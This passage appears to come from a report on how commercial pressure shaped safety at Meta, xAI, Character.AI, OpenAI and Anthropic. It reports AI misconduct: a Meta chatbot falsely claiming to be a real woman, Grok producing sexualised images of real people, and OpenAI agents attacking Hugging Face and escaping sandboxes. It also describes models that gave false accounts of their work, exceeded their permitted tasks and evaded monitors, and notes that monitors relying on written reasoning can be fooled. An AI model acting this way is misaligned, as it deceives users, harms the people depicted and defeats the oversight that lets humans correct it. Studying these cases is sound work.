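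In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), current and former employees said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on increasing engagement with its chatbots. Two people said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta didn't comment on these accounts. Data on time spent will quickly show that a chatbot is boring users, but not that it is harming a child.

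Horwitz also describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had been failing since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York, and he died three days later. The case shows how hard such harm is to count, because his death certificate gives the cause as neck injuries and his family learned about the chatbot only by looking through his phone. He was an adult, so stricter rules for children wouldn't have protected him. Meta didn't comment on his death.

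Meta revised its rules in stages, mostly after outsiders exposed a problem. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with users who said they were minors. Meta called the newspaper's test "manufactured", according to Fortune (2025). In August, after questions from Reuters, Meta deleted the passages about romance with children. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company then made what it called interim changes for teenagers, and that a spokesperson admitted the earlier rules had been inadequate. TechBriefly (2025) describes guidelines from September that prohibited romantic role play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one.

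In October 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents switch off chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Staff had asked for very similar controls 19 months earlier, if the messages in the New Mexico filing are accurate. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The suspension included users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with children in the state, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

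The worldwide suspension shows that Meta could have kept teenagers away from the characters much earlier. In 2024 it could have launched them for adults only, though younger users would then have spent less time on its platforms. The evidence on all four questions is therefore stronger than in the case of GPT-4o, although the claim about who rejected parental controls rests on an employee's message.

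### Grok and the pictures of real people

In the weeks around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with a huge number of requests from users of the social network X to undress people in photographs. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok's account over 24 hours. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

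*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025. X's usual filter for child abuse material compared uploads with a database of known images, so it couldn't detect a picture that Grok had just made.

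For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. That month, xAI built its editing tools into X and let everyone with an account alter a photograph. Other large AI companies strictly limited the editing of images of real people, so a safeguard clearly existed.

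Siddiqui and colleagues also report that Musk repeatedly promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok, in meetings. The company had already released Ani, a sexualised companion character instructed to act as a jealous partner and keep users talking. After the undressing requests spread, Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. Some of that growth may have come from news coverage or a new model, but a manager looking at the figure would have seen no reason to stop.

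User ratings would have been even less help in this case than with GPT-4o, because they come from the person who asks for a picture, not the woman in the photograph.

Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced depend on what counts as sexualised. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group's definition included swimwear, so not every image it counted was illegal.

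The group estimated the figure for children from a sample, finding 101 such images among 20,000 and scaling up, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judgements about a subject's age add further uncertainty. Even 19,000 is very large for 11 days. Musk said he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors, which doesn't contradict the estimate, since a sexualised image need not show nudity. He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that the company immediately fixes any bug that lets someone trick it into doing so.

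The restrictions came in steps, and the first limited who could make images rather than which images they could make:

| Date | Restriction | Who could still make such images |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | None specific to undressing | Anyone with an X account |
| 9 January 2026 | Image tools for paying subscribers only | Subscribers |
| 14 January 2026 | Grok's account on X blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and X blocks generating such images where they are illegal | Some users, through routes the block didn't cover |
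| By October 2026 | UK users of the separate Grok app can't view, make or share pornography | Users elsewhere, subject to local limits |

The argument for the first step was that xAI could identify subscribers from their payment details. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Nolan that people can easily supply false details, and that the change did not alter the model. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". It sharply reduced the number of people with access, but it is a poor example of putting safety before revenue because it gave people who wanted the images a reason to subscribe.

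The second step dealt with the content and also applied to paying users, according to DW. A day later, however, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could edit pictures with a button on X, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make revealing images of real people in the separate Grok app. In October, *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) described new limits in Britain and cited an earlier Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

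Within five days, OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. X took more than two weeks to restrict what all users could make with Grok, although the evidence of harm was public. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the delay, because xAI could have switched the feature off on the first day. But no regulator has yet established that X broke the law in this case. Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, published in October 2026, says that the British regulator had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had failed in its duties. The EU's investigation was also still open in December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of the risk reports X must file under that law had included an assessment of Grok.

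### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented companions, and for three years it let teenagers have long conversations with them. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built an earlier chatbot at Google, but Google declined to release it to the public. They left in 2021 to start Character.AI. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that brand risk was too great for large companies to launch anything fun.

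That remark supports the theory that reputation makes firms careful, but it also shows the theory's limit. Google had a reputation to lose and held back, so a start-up with much less to lose released the product instead. In August 2024, Google paid Character.AI for a licence to its technology and rehired both founders, without having put its own name on the product.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. She alleges that he became dependent on a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, that it had sexual conversations with him, and that Character.AI designed its product to keep children talking. Character.AI told Horwitz that it prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people and that it restricts their interactions with children.

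Her complaint gives one side's account and quotes the most disturbing messages from a long record. A suicide usually has several causes, which a chat log can't separate. The company might reasonably say that in 2022 it hadn't foreseen a death. It had less excuse for not foreseeing that a lonely teenager could become attached to a chatbot, because people have confided in much cruder programs since the 1960s. It also didn't need to predict any particular death to show a crisis line number when a user mentioned suicide.

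Character.AI announced that safeguard on the day Garcia filed her lawsuit, along with a notice after an hour of continuous use. In December 2024, after two more families sued, it introduced a separate, more restricted model for users under 18. It added reports for parents in March 2025. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the families' lawsuits in January 2026, according to a headline in The American Bazaar.

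The company began with notices, which cost almost nothing, and only a year later stopped offering under-18s the conversations that were its product. By its own account, under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so even this strictest measure affected a modest part of its audience. It could have taken that step at launch, though it would have needed a way to check ages, since teenagers can lie about their birthdays.

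The claim that Character.AI knew of a serious danger to teenagers before release remains an allegation. The company sold subscriptions and earned more the more people valued its characters, so a commercial motive can be inferred. That motive is harder to document, because the company hasn't published anything like OpenAI's post-mortem, and a settlement ends the process that would have brought its internal messages into court.

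### Testing times and late safety reports

Four launches are too few to show whether companies in general are testing less. The best evidence on testing time is a Financial Times report from April 2025, in which eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months before. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

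Both accounts could be true. A computer can run a set of questions in an afternoon that once took people weeks, but automation does less for hazards that nobody has written a question about yet. Sycophancy was such a hazard in April 2025, at least in OpenAI's release process, and the testers who simply talked to the model came closest to finding it.

Companies seldom publish how long they tested a model or what they would have done if it had failed, so outsiders can't calculate an industry average.

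Late and missing safety reports are easier to check, because the dates are public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. When a report comes out after launch, customers and outside researchers can't use it to raise objections beforehand. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, though, since a company may finish testing and then take weeks to write up the results.

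In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of the seven companies it assessed (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The project changed its criteria and added companies between the two years, so part of the fall reflects a harder test. The index also measures what companies disclose, not how careful they are.

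Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated "competitive dynamics", defined as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. If companies and governments took no further precautions, the experts put the chance of such a race causing a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6% on average (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are averages of opinion, and the panel didn't measure how long any company had tested its products.

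## What happens to ethics and safety staff inside companies

Many companies employ people to spot harm before a launch. Meta's chief ethicist was among the staff who approved its chatbot rules, and OpenAI's expert testers felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o before the company released it. Their influence depends on when they see a product, whom they report to and whether they can stop a launch.

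### Who can delay a product

Companies organise ethics review in four common ways, and large ones often combine several.

| Form | Who reviews | Usual power to delay a product |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | Specialists who advise many product groups | None of its own: it recommends and managers decide |
| Embedded specialists | Staff who work inside one product group | Whatever the product manager allows |
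| Outside board | Academics, lawyers or campaigners | None, though members can object or resign in public |
| Release committee | Senior staff or directors who see test results before launch | Sometimes a veto, which the chief executive or the board may be able to overturn |

At the robot company, an embedded specialist could have helped in the spring, but by mid-September only someone who could overrule the sales director would have made a difference.

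The burden of proof also matters. When reviewers must show that a product is dangerous to stop its launch, as OpenAI's testers had to with GPT-4o, any doubt favours launching. Requiring a committee to be satisfied before launch makes the same doubt favour waiting.

OpenAI has two such committees. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews test results and makes recommendations to management. OpenAI announced the other, the board's Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024 with Sam Altman in charge, as Morris (2024) reports in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Altman left it that September, when OpenAI said the committee would have the authority to delay a release. A committee is more likely to use a veto if its members aren't also responsible for the launch.

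### The interview studies

Researchers began to interview ethics staff in the late 2010s, after a run of scandals had led technology companies to hire them. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. They called these people "ethics owners", after the corporate term for the person responsible for a project. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. When ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to get ethics into annual staff appraisals, which rewarded revenue, launches and clicks.

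One of them said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. That argument can win a budget, but the budget then goes towards preventing harms that could become expensive scandals. In the disclosure data discussed earlier, companies rarely listed harms to society at large among those risks.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Fourteen of them worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only when the press or a regulator forced them to. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model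 that was about to launch. One recommendation from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference was to give people at several levels of a company veto power.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 2022 interviews with 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The ethics staff found most colleagues friendly, but product teams often consulted them only once a model was trained and the launch was close. By then, changes had to be rushed, if they were possible at all. Staff who had joined a project at the idea stage described much better experiences. Few ethics staff had the authority to insist on a change, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

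One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw anyone manage this. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisation is harder on staff who rely on persuasion than on those with formal authority, because staff who rely on persuasion lose the relationships they depend on. Another interviewee left a company where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if something went wrong and saw no protection for himself.

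These samples are small, and the people in them aren't typical employees. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who declined may have had worse experiences, or nothing to complain about. The researchers also withheld company names, so nobody can check whether a particular product was released with a fault that its ethics staff had reported. But over four years, three groups of researchers heard the same complaint about authority, so it is unlikely to have come from one bad employer.

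### Better jobs, uncertain power

Some things have since improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work in the industry. In the early studies, many developers hadn't thought of fairness as part of their work, and those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative. In studies since 2023, companies have specialist jobs and regular procedures for this testing, and teams more often consider bias while still deciding what to build. At some employers, documenting a model's behaviour well now counts towards staff performance targets, which is close to what the ethics owners of 2019 were asking for.

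Deng and colleagues also find that training is limited and support from employers uneven. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws apply, several studies found companies that formally required fairness tests but rarely provided the people to run them. The review relies mainly on what staff told interviewers. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, and five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. The review is good evidence that the work has become more professional, but it can't show how often an internal reviewer stops a launch.

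Other recent work suggests that the old conflict remains. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites several studies in which managers resisted staff who argued for more responsible products, and the fast, profit-driven pace of work discouraged people from trying.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

The best-known dispute over an ethics researcher concerned a paper. In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote an article on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and offered to agree on a leaving date if it refused.

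Google replied in December that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and objected to an email in which she had criticised its diversity efforts. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru had submitted it one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Members of her team answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice. If so, Google enforced the rule selectively. Two months later it also fired Mitchell, who had been searching company emails for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of its systems.

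Google was already using language models in its search engine, so it had a commercial interest in how people saw them. No known document shows a manager giving that as the reason for Gebru's departure. Its effect on other staff is easier to establish, since many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned it as a sign of the risk they ran.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an outside ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to offer it. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser.

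In June 2022, soon after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to put Taser drones in schools and other public places. Within days, nine of the ethics board's 12 members resigned and Axon paused the project.

Axon knew the objections and went ahead, so the board's formal advice had failed. Members had more influence by resigning, because that made news, but they could do it only once and could no longer review anything afterwards. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which Axon described as early field research. Axon had followed the board's recommendation against face recognition for six years, and dropping it broke no rule.

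Smith said he wanted to stop mass shootings, and he may well have meant it. But the drone would also have been a new product for Axon to sell, so we can't separate that motive from the commercial one in this case.

### Microsoft's two teams

Microsoft had a central office that wrote its rules on responsible AI and an "ethics and society" team that helped designers apply them. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had cut the ethics and society team as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer also quoted a recording from that reorganisation, in which a vice president spoke of strong pressure from top executives to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

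Microsoft replied that it was still investing in the work, and its figures support this. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later it reported more than 400, over half of them full time. The company may have cut one team while adding staff elsewhere. But these totals include people who do the work alongside another job, and they don't show how many sit with a product team while it makes design decisions, as the team it cut did.

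### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Headcounts make Microsoft look better. At OpenAI, the dispute is over a public promise of compute, the computing power a company needs to train and study its models. In July 2023, OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

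The team ended within a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't comment. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI's leaving agreements at the time let it take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known of that clause, that the company had never used it and that it would change the paperwork.

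The promise was vague, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of the total in the fourth year. It was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity is only 10% of the total in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a second-hand summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share of computing power at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. That could fit the last of the three readings, but OpenAI closed the team in its first year, so it never reached the fourth. The company could still argue that other teams used computing power on the same problem, since it said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, but it hasn't published figures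 that would show this.

When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a letter quoted in the same summary, he told the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue above everything else. This is a participant's direct statement of a commercial motive, though the company had turned down his requests. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work should concentrate on testing models in development rather than on theories about future ones. A company could hold that view sincerely, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the computing power or why it refused the requests while the team still existed.

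Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of highly capable future systems and that 16 were left by August 2024. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of such systems.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Leike resigned, whereas Devin Kim says that Elon Musk's xAI forced him out. Kim joined in 2024 as one of the company's first engineers and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court for retaliation and wrongful dismissal, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The companies hadn't responded when the first reports appeared, and what follows is Kim's allegation.

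Kim says he repeatedly warned that releasing Grok without proper safeguards would lead to unlawful discrimination and could help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code. Kim says he then worked on re-testing Grok for bias and arranged to present his findings to company leaders in mid-September. Before he could, his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him they should go their separate ways.

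One allegation concerns Grok Code 1, a model for programmers. Financial Express quotes the complaint as stating that Ba "would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one" and that Musk had to intervene. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented the model to avoid tests that EU law required. If a court accepted this account, it would be the clearest example of a safety trade-off in the cases so far.

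But the remark is one man's report of a conversation, and even in the complaint Ba talks about performance rather than money. Kim also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. By his account, the problem was a manager defying company policy, not a company choosing profit. The two can overlap, because a manager who expects the company to judge him on a model's performance has a reason to ignore a policy that slows it down.

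xAI had made promises about exactly this situation. In its safety framework it undertakes to let employees report breaches anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 75% for its "speak-up culture" on the strength of that wording, while noting that there was little detail. The score measures what the company has written down, and Kim's case may become the first public test of what it does.

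### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Both had also campaigned to keep AI models' written reasoning readable. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, which gives monitors a chance to notice bad intentions.

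The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began searching for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in meetings that began at the same time.

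| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups | He had permission and removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and didn't remove it when she asked |

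Wang adds that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's "near-term interests".

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Its research leaders said in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three describe, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal wasn't an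 approved channel but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

Misconduct is a serious possibility. A company looking for a leak can't check messages that have deleted themselves, and the design of a leading model is very valuable to a rival. Even Anthropic, which promised outside evaluators the access its employees have, asks its staff not to share model designs with METR. OpenAI had also tolerated open criticism for a long time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

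However, OpenAI gave the three nothing in writing and has not named a specific document or disclosure. It says it keeps employment matters private, but that is a weaker reason for silence now that the three have discussed their dismissals publicly. There is also a precedent from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, a former member, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board.

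Balesni has allowed for an innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it was only "a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people.

Commercial interest is part of the dispute whoever is right, because outside auditors need to see things that the company wants to hide from competitors. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked for clear rules on how staff may work with auditors. That request makes sense even if the dismissals were fair, because staff who don't know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal will probably avoid all of them, including the ones an audit depends on. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and would soon announce contracts with outside assessors. It had already run a trial with METR and Redwood Research, another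 non-profit, although METR said OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could publish.

### When safety work moves into other teams

Companies that close a safety team usually say the work continues elsewhere. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks such as AI help with weapons, lost two leaders in under a year. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said in April 2025 that OpenAI had spread the team's work across several groups and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The departing leader had moved to a healthcare project.

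Placing specialists inside product groups can be an improvement. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had the most influence when they joined a project early, which is easier for a specialist who works with the engineers every day than for a central team that hears about a product a week before launch. But a specialist inside a product group usually reports to the manager whose launch they might delay.

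Teams can also leave safety work to one another. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports on interviews with product managers about their use of generative AI. Some, usually at larger companies, had done little about responsible use because they believed other teams were handling it. One said he trusted colleagues to have approved a tool already, given how many teams had to look at anything before it went to market. If those colleagues make the same assumption about him, nobody reviews the product.

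Published figures rarely help outsiders judge such changes. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in the journal Science for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. The leading companies seldom publish the share they spend, and the figure would be easy to inflate because some work, such as a test that makes a chatbot more reliable, is both safety work and product development. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how many people can delay a launch, how often they have done so and who can overrule them.

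## When caution cost money: restraint kept and promises revised

Ethics and safety staff can seldom force a company to delay a product, but companies do sometimes delay products or turn down customers even when no court or regulator orders them to. Critics expect such cases to be rare and short-lived, while people who think safety is profitable expect companies to earn the money back later.

A safety delay counts as real restraint if the company gave up something measurable, nobody forced it to, and it kept to its decision when rivals didn't follow. The robot company, for example, might announce that it will deliver its hospital carts two weeks late to run extra safety tests. If the wheels were going to be late anyway, it has given up nothing. The hospital's insurer may have required the tests, or the company may cancel them after three days because a rival can deliver at once.

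This test measures only what caution cost the firm, and an expensive delay can make almost no difference to safety.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared.

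OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gives no sum. The only figure it publishes is for monitoring. Automated systems now check what the models do and flag suspicious behaviour, using computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. With a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI can therefore do only about five-sixths as much of that work. The two-week pause took up about 4% of a year, so the monitoring may well cost more than the pause if OpenAI keeps it up. It may also catch less than OpenAI hopes, because the monitors rely partly on the models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims.

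A month later, OpenAI paused a second time, halting training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had again escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) because the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards.

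Both pauses delayed OpenAI's work, though outsiders can't put a price on the delay. But OpenAI probably had little choice. Uber also stopped testing on public roads the day after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and few people would call that restraint. A company whose agents have just broken into a stranger's computers can expect lawsuits if it happens again. The pauses were also too short to show what OpenAI would do if a rival pulled ahead. David Robinson's essay, published two days after the second pause ended, still described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", CNA reports.

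### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the reason was a test result and not an accident. The company announced it on 28 September, shortly before its developer conference. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

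OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new top model. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the announcement, so at least one rival was not holding back its models. OpenAI's decision to delay comes closer to passing the test than either pause.

It is unclear whether OpenAI held the replacement to the same standard, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. It was also better at evading monitors in some tests. Jain had objected to GPT-6.1 partly because of how it told users about the work it had done. The new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse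 than GPT-6. Or OpenAI may have accepted a similar fault the second time, with seven weeks of sales already lost. Outsiders could tell which explanation was right if the company published the pass mark before it ran the tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, and that this slows its releases.

A company that holds back a release also gives up less than it seems to, because it can still use the model for its own research, which may be worth more to it than a few weeks of sales. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of their newest models may never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic commented that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, hadn't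 been released.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. No incident had prompted the delay, and he said Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by then. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues.

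WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, a complete six-week stop would forgo about as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have in 2025.

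But Anthropic's research didn't stop. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the delay and of two other measures in Amodei's essay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results:

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, if kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
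| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required of all companies | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
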